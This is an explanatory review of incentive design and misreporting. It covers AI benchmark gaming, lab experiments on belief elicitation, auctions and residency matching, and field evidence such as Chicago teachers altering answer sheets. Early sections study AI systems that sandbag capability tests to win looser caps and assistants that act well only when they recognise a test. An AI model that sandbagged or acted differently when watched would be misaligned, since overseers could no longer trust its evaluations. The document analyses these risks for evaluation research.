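These medians describe a typical system, which starts well below the top, but the systems most likely to reach first place by cheating are already close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 systems could come first by training on at most five tasks under the arithmetic mean, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. By this measure, pairwise majority is safer there than the mean win rate. On MMLU, three of the 22 systems could come first this way under the arithmetic mean, but only one could under the mean win rate. That one must be the leader, because it needs no extra training.

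The calculations assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it, does not lower scores on other tasks and provokes no response from rivals. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that real cheating may work less well. Under the mean win rate, the order of two systems can also depend on which other systems are on the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, used mean scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

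They also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate. No known method is therefore guaranteed to find this set quickly for every benchmark, however many tasks it has, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and real benchmarks are small. With 24 tasks there are fewer than 17 million possible sets, and Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum for each system with standard optimisation software. Fast methods can also find a set that takes nearly as little effort, which is enough for a cheat.

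### Private test items

A designer can keep test items private to make them harder to train on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effects of this in a market with six developers, an evaluator, 51 groups of consumers, funders, a regulator and the media. Over 40 monthly rounds, the developers learn from their scores which abilities each benchmark rewards, and adjust their spending. Either language models or fixed rules make the organisations' decisions, depending on the run.

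For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues compare the published score with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures. Switching from public to private items narrows the gap on most benchmarks but widens it on a few. The gap can widen because the private items may weight abilities differently.

Suppose a system rates 0.9 for reasoning and 0.5 for communication, and consumers care about both equally, so their satisfaction is 0.7. A public test that gives reasoning a weight of 60% produces a score of 0.74. If the private items give reasoning a weight of 80%, the score on them is 0.82, which is further from consumers' satisfaction. Keeping items private makes it harder to train for the test but does not correct weights that differ from consumers' priorities.

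Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They built in a mismatch between benchmarks and consumers' needs, so the gap is partly assumed. The published score is the best of a series of noisy measurements and can never fall, so luck alone tends to push it above a system's true ability.

Private tests also cost money to maintain. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that users learn little from an item once every leading system gets it right, so designers must keep commissioning harder ones from a small number of experts. In their model, a benchmark's producer receives only part of a good test's benefit to society, so it spends too little on keeping the benchmark informative.

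### Systems that can hide their ability

An AI system may itself have a reason to do badly on a test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither what a system can do nor what it prefers, where "prefers" can be just shorthand for consistent behaviour. The designer commits in advance to a rule that sets the system's permissions or rewards according to its test performance. The key assumption is that a system can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability.

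In their example of sandbagging, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The system knows the right number but prefers to exceed it by an amount *b*, its bias. Its capability is the highest number it can choose. The designer doesn't know the right number, so she can only cap the system's choice. Her loss is the square of the difference between the system's choice and the right number.

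If the designer knew *b* and the system were capable enough, she would set the cap at 1 − *b*. The cap then affects the system's choice only when the right number is above 1 − 2*b*. Those numbers average 1 − *b*, so the cap is the best single action for all of them.

Suppose the system is equally likely to be weak (able to go up to 0.75) or strong (able to go up to 1). If the weak system has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the designer wants a cap of 0.6 for the weak system and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong system gains nothing by pretending to be weak, because it would get a tighter cap. The weak system would prefer the looser cap but cannot pass the test. The designer therefore does as well as if she had known which type of system she was dealing with.

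If the biases are reversed, she would like to let the weak system go up to its limit of 0.75 and cap the strong one at 0.6. But the strong system would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit. To prevent this, she must give the strong system a cap at least as high as the weak one's. Her best option is to cap both at about 0.71, which she could have done without a test.

Bergemann and colleagues prove this more generally. If bias falls as capability rises, testing lets the designer do as well as she could with full knowledge. If bias rises with capability, testing does no better than a single cap. If bias first rises and then falls, she should treat some intermediate systems alike but can relax the cap for those that prove very capable.

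AI companies already make the release of a system depend on tests of its dangerous capabilities. The model suggests that this gives a system a reason to sandbag when a lower score brings more freedom. The system would have to anticipate the consequences of its score, or training would have to have favoured behaviour that looks like such anticipation. The designer must also know how bias varies with capability, which would be hard to establish for systems that hide what they can do.

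Cheating by developers undermines the assumption that systems cannot fake ability. A weak, strongly biased system that had memorised the answers to a hard test could pass as a strong, well-behaved one and get the looser cap, even in the case where testing was supposed to work perfectly.

Proper scoring rules offer only limited help. Bergemann and colleagues observe that rewarding a system for how well its reports match the world can reveal what it knows, but not what it prefers or is able to do. With several systems, the designer can also score each one's reports about the others. If the systems hold different beliefs about one another, the designer can in theory use these scores to get any feasible behaviour. But this relies on being able to give rewards as large as necessary without any loss to the designer.

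### Do the models leave out too much?

Each of these models leaves out something that matters in practice, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to take a design directly from one of them. Haupt and colleagues would give extra weight to items that are valuable and precisely measured. But if a few items carry most of the weight, a developer can reach the top by training on those few, a danger that Gordienko and colleagues study. Neither model covers both concerns, so a designer can't use either to decide how to balance them. Dave and colleagues include far more of the market, but their model has so many settings that it is harder to see which ones produce the result.

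Simple models are useful for finding the assumption on which an argument depends. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) defend the models in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* on these grounds, describing them as illustrations. In one, a company believes there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned and would deliberately write insecure code. It gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and will release it if it finds nothing wrong. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on a random 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. But if it could tell tests from real use, it would behave well in all the tests, and a clean record would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%. The company would therefore learn more by finding out whether the assistant can recognise a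 test than by running another 1,000 tests.

The models also show only that a player could gain by gaming a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of actual gaming by comparing estimates of the same systems' capabilities from two sets of benchmarks. Developers were thought to have optimised for one of the sets. The estimates from that set were only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the comparison averages over many systems, it cannot rule out gaming by a particular developer.

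## Laboratory experiments: how people respond to truthful mechanisms

A truthful mechanism works as intended only if participants can see that honesty is their best choice, or believe it when told. When experimenters assign people a belief, a valuation or an order of preference, many misreport it, and they usually lose money by doing so. Yet economists prefer to forecast behaviour by assuming that people will act as incentive compatibility predicts, as Rees-Jones (2024) explains in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*.

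### A scoring rule that pays in chances

When experimenters paid people by the quadratic rule, their reports tended to be too close to 50%. Economists blamed risk aversion, which gives forecasters a reason to hedge. In 2013, Hossain and Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule to remove this motive. Under their rule, the forecaster's quadratic score determines her chance of winning a fixed prize. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk should make no difference, and reporting what she believes gives her the best chance of winning.

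Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she has a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, or 84% overall. If she reports 0.7, the two chances are 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The experimenter can run the rule without mentioning squares by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one.

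In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the rule on 299 students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. The experimenters told each student the probability that it had picked the red urn (the prior), which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and then asked how likely red was. To answer truthfully, the student only had to repeat the prior. The prize was $8.

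The experimenters told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but varied what other information they gave. One group saw on the screen the two chances of winning for any report they considered, and a second group also had a calculator that combined the two into an overall chance. A third group read how the two random numbers worked but saw no figures, and a fourth got neither the description nor the figures. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the prior.

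| What students knew about the payments | All priors | Prior of 0.5 | Other priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Students who could see exactly what honesty would earn them were the least honest. In that group, 85% misreported at least once, compared with half of those who were shown no figures. The average misreport was about 17 percentage points from the prior, too far to be a minor slip.

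The figures also affected the direction of the errors. With the figures on screen, students moved an off-centre prior towards 50% in 28.3% of cases and towards the nearer extreme in 17.2%. Students without the figures moved it towards 50% in 5.8% of cases. Students then saw balls drawn from the urn and revised their estimates. When the evidence pointed clearly but not conclusively to one urn, those with the figures answered exactly 50% about four times as often as those without.

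Another group began with no figures but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues take this as further evidence that knowing the incentives pulls reports towards the centre. Their figures support only part of that claim, because in the last two rounds these students moved off-centre priors towards the nearer extreme three times as often as towards 50%. They may have been reacting to the feedback, which gave only the chance for the colour that had come up. A bolder report in favour of that colour would have earned a higher chance.

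### Testing the incentives directly

Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for behavioural incentive compatibility, the requirement that the incentives make real participants more truthful. First, telling people about the incentives should increase truthful reporting. Second, if people choose directly among the payments, with no mention of beliefs, most should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

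The urn experiment tests the first condition. To test the second, the experimenters asked 162 people to choose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. One pair, for example, had a red ticket with a 96% chance of winning $8 and a blue ticket with a 36% chance. The experimenters told them the probability that the red ticket, rather than the blue one, would count. When that probability was 20%, about half of the participants chose a pair with more equal chances than the best pair, and a fifth chose one with less equal chances. At 30%, the shares were 38% and 19%. The binarized rule therefore failed both conditions, although the experimenters had not told participants how to find the best pair.

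Danz and colleagues found the same failure when they repeated the comparison online with the ordinary quadratic rule. Students misreported off-centre priors 39.2% of the time with the figures and 25.6% without them. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), confirmed the pull to the centre with additional checks. It used the original experiments' data, so it supports the analysis but isn't independent evidence about how people behave.

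Earlier studies still support paying for accuracy. They found that incentive-compatible rules elicit better reports than other payment rules, which elicit better reports than no payment. The damage came from showing the detailed figures, as most earlier studies using the binarized rule had done.

### A distorted finding about confidence

Biased reports matter most when researchers use them to explain something else. In 2007, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more willing than women to be paid by tournament results, partly because they were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 142 students in California, who added two-digit numbers in groups of four. They used the binarized rule to ask the students how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth, and showed only some of them the figures.

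Without the figures, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. The men's estimates had been further from the centre, so they had further to move. Among students who hadn't seen the figures, controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 26 to 15 points. Among those who had, the gap barely changed, going from 36 to 38 points. A researcher who had run only the version with the figures would have concluded that confidence did not help explain the gap.

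The samples are small, however, and the two confidence gaps have standard errors of 5 and 6 points, so chance could account for the difference between them. Recalde and Vesterlund provide better evidence that the gap exists. They repeated the original design with 263 students in 2022, simply paid them for guessing their rank correctly, and found a large confidence gap that partly explained who chose the tournament. Pęski and Stewart's objection that such a payment can reward deliberately poor performance applies to this method too, but its incentives are easy to understand and leave no room for shading answers towards the centre. Danz and colleagues suggest that researchers should often settle for coarser questions like this, such as whether a probability is above 30%, and attach a clearer reward to the right answer.

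### Sealed bids and rising clocks

In a second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to her. Kagel and Levin reported in 1993 that people in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than that. They may be slow to learn from experience, because overbidding costs a bidder money only when the highest rival bid falls between her value and her own bid.

In 2017, Shengwu Li compared sealed bids with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises steadily, each bidder decides when to drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. A bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches her value, and if everyone does this, the winner and the price are the same as with honest sealed bids. But people came much closer to playing truthfully in the clock auction than with sealed bids.

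Li's explanation rests on obvious strategy-proofness, a stronger property than strategy-proofness. A mechanism has it if, at any point where a participant might first depart from the truth, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose the auction clock shows 80 and a bidder values the object at 100. If she drops out, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at 100, at worst she also gets nothing, so dropping out early can't be better. Once the clock reaches 100, leaving gives her nothing, and staying can at best win her the object for what it is worth to her, so staying can't be better either. She can work this out without considering what her rivals might do.

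The sealed-bid auction lacks this property. At worst, bidding 100 gets her nothing, while at best, bidding 110 gains her nearly 100, if all her rivals bid close to zero. To see that 110 is no better, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible value of the highest rival bid, which economists call contingent reasoning. A clock auction removes the need for this because at each point she decides only whether to stay in at the current price.

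In 2022, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that bidders in a sealed-bid auction are more truthful if the experimenter merely describes it as a clock auction. Each bidder still submits a single number in advance, so the auction is no more obviously strategy-proof than before. At least part of the clock's advantage may therefore come from how it directs people's attention rather than from obvious strategy-proofness.

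In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put results from these and other auction experiments on a common scale to compare people with language models. They rarely had the individual bids, so they simulated bids that matched the published averages. Their estimates of how far people deviated are therefore rough, but in nearly all their simulations people came closer to the theoretical bid in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. People also came closer to it in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid and has to work out how far below her value to go. A strategy-proof rule thus seems to help even if people don't respond to it perfectly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the theoretical bid in a first-price auction assumes that bidders don't mind risk, so a cautious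 bidder who bids above it may not be making a mistake.

### Medical students and the residency match

Deferred acceptance has no equivalent of the clock. A student who truthfully ranks her favourite hospital first could, at worst, end up at her last choice or without a place, while putting a safer hospital first could, at best, get her a place there. Honesty is still her best strategy, but not obviously so. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no procedure guaranteed to produce stable matches is obviously strategy-proof.

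American medical students are a good test of whether people can cope without that property. They rank hospital training programmes in a national match that uses a version of deferred acceptance. They get a lot of advice about it, and the result shapes their careers. For *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 of these students from 25 medical schools in 2017, just after the students had submitted their real rankings and before they knew the results.

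Each student ranked five imaginary programmes with ten places each, in competition with 49 simulated students. A matched student got a gift card for $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the programme, and an unmatched student got $5. The experimenters gave each student a random test score that affected how the programmes ranked her. They told her that the procedure was the one used in the national match, and linked to its training materials. Every student had a chance of matching with every programme. Anyone who preferred more money to less should have ranked all five by the value of the card.

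Of the 1,714 students, 23.3% misreported their preferences. Most of them ranked the programmes in the wrong order, and the rest left some out or did both. They earned $18.20 on average, about a fifth less than the $22.80 that truthful students earned. Part of that difference arose because students with low assigned scores were both more likely to misreport and less likely to get a good match. But misreporters also earned less than truthful students with similar scores, and lost the most when their scores were high.

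Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the medical school admission test were 5 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were 3 points more likely. The random test score also made a difference of 4 points, so students' positions in the market affected them independently of their ability. Overconfident students did better than equally able students who weren't overconfident, perhaps because they overestimated their position. Women were 8 points more likely than men to misreport.

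Students who had received advice from the national match's website were 10 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully, after controlling for the other factors the researchers measured. With the same controls, advice from other students made no difference, and much of the advice students described was wrong. Rees-Jones and Skowronek did not assign the advice at random, so careful students may simply have been more likely to read the website.

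### Can a better description help?

If people misreport because they don't understand the mechanism, a clearer explanation should help. The usual explanation of deferred acceptance takes a student through the applications and rejections. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* proposes instead describing the menu of colleges she could get. To find the menu, the organisers leave her out and run the procedure with colleges making the offers. Her menu consists of every college that prefers her to the student it gets in that run, and she receives the college on it that she ranked highest. This description makes it obvious that her ranking can't change the menu.

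*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested five descriptions on 542 people, some online and others at Cornell University. After training, each person played ten rounds against three computerised rivals for four prizes worth different amounts of money, then answered eighteen questions about strategy-proofness. Nobody advised participants on how to rank the prizes.

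| What participants learned | Average score on the questions | Rounds with prizes ranked by value |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| Usual step-by-step procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, and how to calculate it | 58% | 50% |
| Menu, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |

Knowing how the procedure works did little to help people see that honesty is safe. After learning the usual steps, 76% of participants could work out an entire allocation correctly at the first attempt. But they scored hardly better on questions about strategy-proofness than people who knew almost nothing about the procedure. Five of the questions asked how to earn the most money, and more than half of the participants who had learned the steps got all five wrong. Guesses would have been right about half the time, so these participants had confidently reached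 the wrong conclusion, for example that they should take the other participants' likely rankings into account.

The short menu description gave the best understanding. In that group, 28% answered at least 17 of the 18 questions correctly, compared with 5% of those who had learned the usual steps. Adding the calculation largely cancelled the benefit, probably because the details obscured the main point. Only 44% of people who learned the full menu method could carry it out without error.

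Even the short version had only a modest effect on behaviour. People who had learned it ranked the prizes by value in 59% of rounds, barely more than the 56% for the usual description. Within every group, understanding and behaviour were closely related. People who scored below about 75% on the questions ranked truthfully about half the time, whatever their exact score, while most of those above that level did so in 80% to 100% of rounds. A description may therefore change people's behaviour only if it gives them a nearly complete understanding. This evidence is only correlational, though, and people who reason well may do better at both tasks.

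Organisers can't easily build the short menu argument into the usual explanation either. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* shows that a small change in the order of the steps reveals the menu for a different matching procedure, top trading cycles, but proves that no similarly small change does so for deferred acceptance. The menu version also describes only one student's result at a time, so she can't tell that the organisers will never give the same place to two people.

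Organisers could instead tell people to be honest. The national match for doctors used to introduce a video about its algorithm by mentioning that the research behind it had won a Nobel Prize, and then urged applicants to rank programmes by their true preferences. Such advice may work for people who trust it and have no other information. The students in the urn experiment also heard that accuracy paid best, but those who could see the figures often ignored this advice.

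### Why people misreport

The low cost of misreporting can't explain why people do it, let alone why they lean towards 50%, though it is a common explanation. In the urn experiment, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowered a student's chance of an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for only one of the three guesses in each of two rounds, so any given guess had a 1 in 15 chance of counting, and the error cost about half a cent on average. But students who couldn't see the figures faced equally small penalties and made about half as many errors. Small penalties also can't explain why medical students risked missing a $50 gift card, although those students did misreport more often when their low scores left them with less to lose.

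There is stronger evidence that people have trouble reasoning case by case. A clock, a change of wording and a calculator each made people more truthful, although none of them changes the best strategy. The calculator also eliminated the imbalance between errors towards the centre and errors towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that, among students who saw the figures, 25% of the misreports of off-centre priors came from failing to combine the two chances of winning, 38% would have occurred without the figures, and the remaining 37% came from some other feature of the incentives.

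That remainder may include hedging, which means giving up some overall chance of winning to do reasonably well whichever outcome occurs. Hedging is tempting because a student who is 99% sure of red and reports 89% raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it by only about one point if the urn is red. Some students said afterwards that they had hedged. Economists have suggested a related motive in matching, that people avoid ranking a programme first because they would be disappointed to miss it. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested this by asking a random half of the students, just before they submitted their rankings, where they expected to match. Asking made no difference, although one question may be too weak to change how disappointed people expect to be.

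Distrust of the organisers seems to matter less. Of the medical students, 97.3% trusted the national match to run the algorithm honestly. Those who didn't were not significantly less truthful, though there were so few of them that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the urn experiment, the students who had to take the experimenters' word for everything were the most honest. But they had an obvious number to repeat, and may have repeated it because it was the natural answer rather than to win the prize.

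### Mistakes and small stakes

All these misreports lowered the participant's expected earnings, so none of them was gaming. Whether they were mistakes depends on what the participant wanted. One student in the urn experiment mostly reported about 50% because she was averse to risk and liked having a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. But with a single prize, the only risk is not winning it, and when the prior was 0.8, an honest report would have cut that risk from 25% to 16%. She was mistaken unless she valued equal chances for their own sake. Another student reported 50% in the mistaken belief that it was "my best chance of making the most money".

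In the experiment with five descriptions, participants could see who had priority for each prize. In some rounds, a participant had the highest priority for the prize that was worth most to her, so she was certain to get it if she ranked it first. Participants ranked another prize first in 34% of those rounds, not much below the 40% for all rounds. They had nothing to hedge against, so this was almost certainly a mistake. Overbidding in a second-price auction is also a mistake, unless the bidder enjoys winning enough to pay for it.

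One participant's mistake can benefit another, as when a student leaves a good programme off her list and someone else gets the place. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that the gains go to those who understand the mechanism best. In their experiment, this favoured men and overconfident students as well as able ones.

Laboratory stakes are too small to show how often people would misreport when a career or a house depended on it. The medical students had just made such a decision under the same rules, so their errors are harder to attribute to unfamiliarity with the task. Those who admitted misreporting in the real match misreported in the experiment 33% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, and researchers have found apparent mistakes in real matches too. But a student who spends months on her real ranking may take more care over it than over a ten-minute survey. Comparisons between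 experimental groups are more reliable than the misreporting rates, because the groups faced the same stakes and differed only in what they saw or how the experimenter described the rules.

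## Field records: gaming and mistakes when people are evaluated

People misreport their preferences to truthful mechanisms even when a scholarship or a career is at stake. They usually gain nothing by it, and some lose thousands of dollars. But when officials judge schools and hospitals by test scores or waiting times, teachers and managers can profit from distorting the figures, and some do. Researchers look for traces of both the mistakes and the manipulation in the records.

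### Applicants who turned down free money

Until 2014, Israelis applying for graduate places in psychology waited for offers by phone in three rounds, and often had to choose between a safe offer and the chance of a better one. The universities then adopted a version of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately, so they could put programme A with funding first, programme B second and programme A without funding third. Scholarships for a master's degree ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year.

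Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, used pairs of funded and unfunded places on the same programme to detect misreporting. They assumed that almost everybody would prefer a place with a scholarship to the same place without one. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no obligations, and the organisers promised to keep the lists secret. They therefore counted an applicant as misreporting if the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or listed only that place. In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place on a programme that also offered funded ones, and 137 of them (19.5%) contained such a misreport. About half of the 137 left out the funded place, and about half ranked it below the unfunded one.

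Ignorance of the rules and careless clicking are unlikely explanations. Every email from the matching system advised applicants to rank truthfully, and the website displayed an alert if they listed only one version of a place. A general dislike of scholarships cannot explain all the cases either, because 24 of the 289 lists that included several such programmes put the funded version first for one programme but not for another.

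Weaker applicants misreported more often, and those whom no programme was willing to accept were about twice as likely to misreport as the others. Most misreports therefore did no harm, because the applicant would not have won a scholarship anyway. Hassidim and colleagues re-ran the match with corrected lists for 130 of the misreporting applicants. Three of them would have won a scholarship if they had ranked the funded version just above the unfunded one, and ten if they had ranked it first.

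The records also show that surveys can undercount misreporting. Of 53 misreporting applicants who answered a telephone survey, only 29 admitted it. In an earlier survey by Rees-Jones, 17% of 579 American medical students said their list for the residency match did not reflect their true preferences, and 5% gave strategic reasons. If American students are equally reluctant to admit misreporting, the true figures are higher.

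### Hungarian college admissions

College admissions in Hungary are a much larger test of the same kind. About 100,000 people a year apply through a version of deferred acceptance, and many programmes offer the same place with and without a tuition waiver. The application fee depends on the number of programmes, so listing both the funded and unfunded versions of one programme costs nothing extra. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of applicants nevertheless gave up the chance of a waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600.

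An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), reports that 41% of lists included an unfunded place, and the method can detect a mistake only in those lists. Of these, 27% contained a mistake. Among applicants straight from school, those with better grades and numeracy made fewer mistakes. Richer applicants made more, as did those who lived in Budapest, although they probably had better access to information.

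Applicants also made more mistakes when waivers were harder to get. In 2012 the Hungarian government cut the number of funded places in business, law and the social sciences by 81%. Among school-leavers, the share of applications to these fields that contained a mistake rose from 5.5% before the cut to 24.7% in 2013, while the share in other fields hardly changed. The government also began to require students who accepted a waiver to work in Hungary after graduating or repay the money. This might have deterred some applicants, but the rule applied to every field, so it can't easily explain a rise in only these three. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* concludes that such mistakes respond to economic incentives.

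Hungarian applicants ranked the unfunded version above the funded one in about 2.5% of the lists where this could be detected, compared with 10% in Israel. Shorrer and Sóvágó suggest that the way officials explain the Hungarian system helps. Officials tell applicants that each place has a published cutoff score, and that an applicant gets the highest place on her list whose cutoff she meets. This resembles the menu description that improved people's understanding in the laboratory. However, the two countries differ in many other ways that could contribute to the gap.

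### Mistake, indifference or fear of disappointment?

Shorrer and Sóvágó think that most of these applicants left out the funded place because they believed they had almost no chance of getting it. If an applicant's chance really is zero, leaving it out does her no harm. This would explain why mistakes are more common for selective programmes, among weak applicants, and among richer applicants, who have less reason to care about a waiver. However, many of these applicants must have been too pessimistic, because at least one in eight would have received the waiver.

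In *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019) argue that some misreporting may be deliberate. In their model, people compare what they get with what they expected, and disappointments affect them more than pleasant surprises of the same size.

Suppose an applicant is sure of an unfunded place and would have a 10% chance of a $10,000 scholarship if she asked for it. A simple version of the model gives her request the following value:

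1. The chance of the scholarship is worth 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000.
2. If she wins, she gets $10,000 when she had a 90% chance of getting nothing, a pleasant surprise worth $9,000 to her. This happens one time in ten, so it adds $900.
3. If she loses, she misses a 10% chance of $10,000, a disappointment of $1,000. If disappointments count three times as much as surprises, this costs her $3,000 nine times in ten, or $2,700 on average.

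In total, asking for the scholarship leaves her $800 worse off, so she should leave it out. If her chance were 60%, asking would leave her $1,200 better off. If disappointments counted only twice as much as surprises, she should ask no matter how small her chance. The model therefore requires fairly strong loss aversion, and it explains why people would leave out long shots in particular.

This version of the model doesn't explain why richer Hungarians made more mistakes. If money matters half as much to an applicant, every amount in the calculation halves and her best choice stays the same. Leaving out the funded place also only partly protects an applicant in Hungary from disappointment, because she can compare her score with the cutoff and find out that she would have received a waiver.

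### Telling the explanations apart

*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that varied the risk of disappointment while keeping the prizes the same. The 500 participants, 304 of whom had been candidates in the Israeli match, each faced ten imaginary admission problems with cash prizes under one of four versions of deferred acceptance. In one version, schools made offers in real time and the participant chose which offer to keep. The paper proves that, in a large market, even a very loss-averse person should always keep the best offer. In the other three versions, participants either ranked the schools in advance or applied to them one at a time, so they risked being rejected by a school they had hoped for. The table gives the share of problems in which participants did not follow the true order of the prizes.

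| Participant's chances of a good school | Offers in real time | Other three versions | Model's prediction for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 19% | 33–48% | 24–31% |
| Medium | 16% | 30–37% | 12–24% |
| Strong | 16% | 19–22% | 0% |

The pattern fits loss aversion well, and the researchers took its strength from earlier work instead of adjusting it to fit their results. But in every version, the model could not explain 16% to 22% of behaviour, probably because some participants were confused or careless. Most of the extra misreporting also had little effect on what participants earned.

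Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues know of no model of confusion that predicts all of their results, but confusion could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who wrongly believes that ranking a school first improves her chance of getting in would also avoid ambitious choices when competition is strong, and would have no list to distort when offers arrive in real time. Some applicants in the Israeli match apparently held this belief. When researchers asked applicants why they had misreported, they most often said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them. The first answer fits every explanation, but applicants who gave the second misunderstood how the match works.

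The lists could provide a stricter test. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) proves that an untruthful list can be a loss-averse student's best choice only if it has a particular pattern. If many students submitted untruthful lists without that pattern, loss aversion could not explain them. To run this test, researchers would need to know how students really ranked the schools, which the scholarship method reveals only for pairs of places on the same programme.

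Some people may also value a place more because they ranked it highly. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, cite school administrators who say parents dislike getting a school low on their list. To test this, they asked participants how much they valued various goods, used the participants' rankings to allocate a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and some pens, and then asked each participant to value the item they received again. With a strategy-proof procedure, participants who got their first choice valued it $2.87 more than before on average, and those who got their last choice valued it $0.69 less. The averages showed no clear pattern with a second procedure that wasn't strategy-proof. Even the first result is open to doubt, because someone who had come to like the mug more since the first valuation would both rank it higher and value it more.

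If people do care about rank, a list that looks mistaken may reflect what they want. But this theory is hard to refute. According to Kloosterman and Troyan, Meisner proved in a 2023 paper that any untruthful ranking could be optimal for such a person, if she held certain beliefs about her chances.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In the matches, an applicant who misreported could only hurt her own chances, but a Chicago teacher in the 1990s could raise her class's scores by filling in or correcting the answer sheets after the test. From 1996, pupils in certain grades had to reach a minimum test score to move up, and the city put schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm.

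Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for evidence of cheating in *Rotten Apples* (2003). Good teaching also raises scores, so they combined two signs to tell the two apart.

1. Cheating raises this year's scores without teaching the pupils anything, so a class's scores jump one year and then show little or no gain the next. Pupils of a good teacher should keep more of what they gained.
2. A teacher who changes many answer sheets in a hurry tends to leave suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers on many sheets, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

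Either sign can occur by chance, but if the two were unrelated, only one class in 400 would be in the top 5% for both. Jacob and Levitt found far more than that, and estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also became more common in low-achieving classes after the stakes rose.

In 2002 the school system let the researchers test their method by setting new exams in more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating. Classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random. This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers chose the suspects before seeing the new results. According to Levitt and Stephen Dubner's book *Freakonomics* (2005), the city had strong enough evidence to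 dismiss only about a dozen teachers, but cheating fell by more than 30% the following year. If so, well over half of the cheating continued after the audit. The method would miss teachers who gave pupils extra time or altered only a few answers.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

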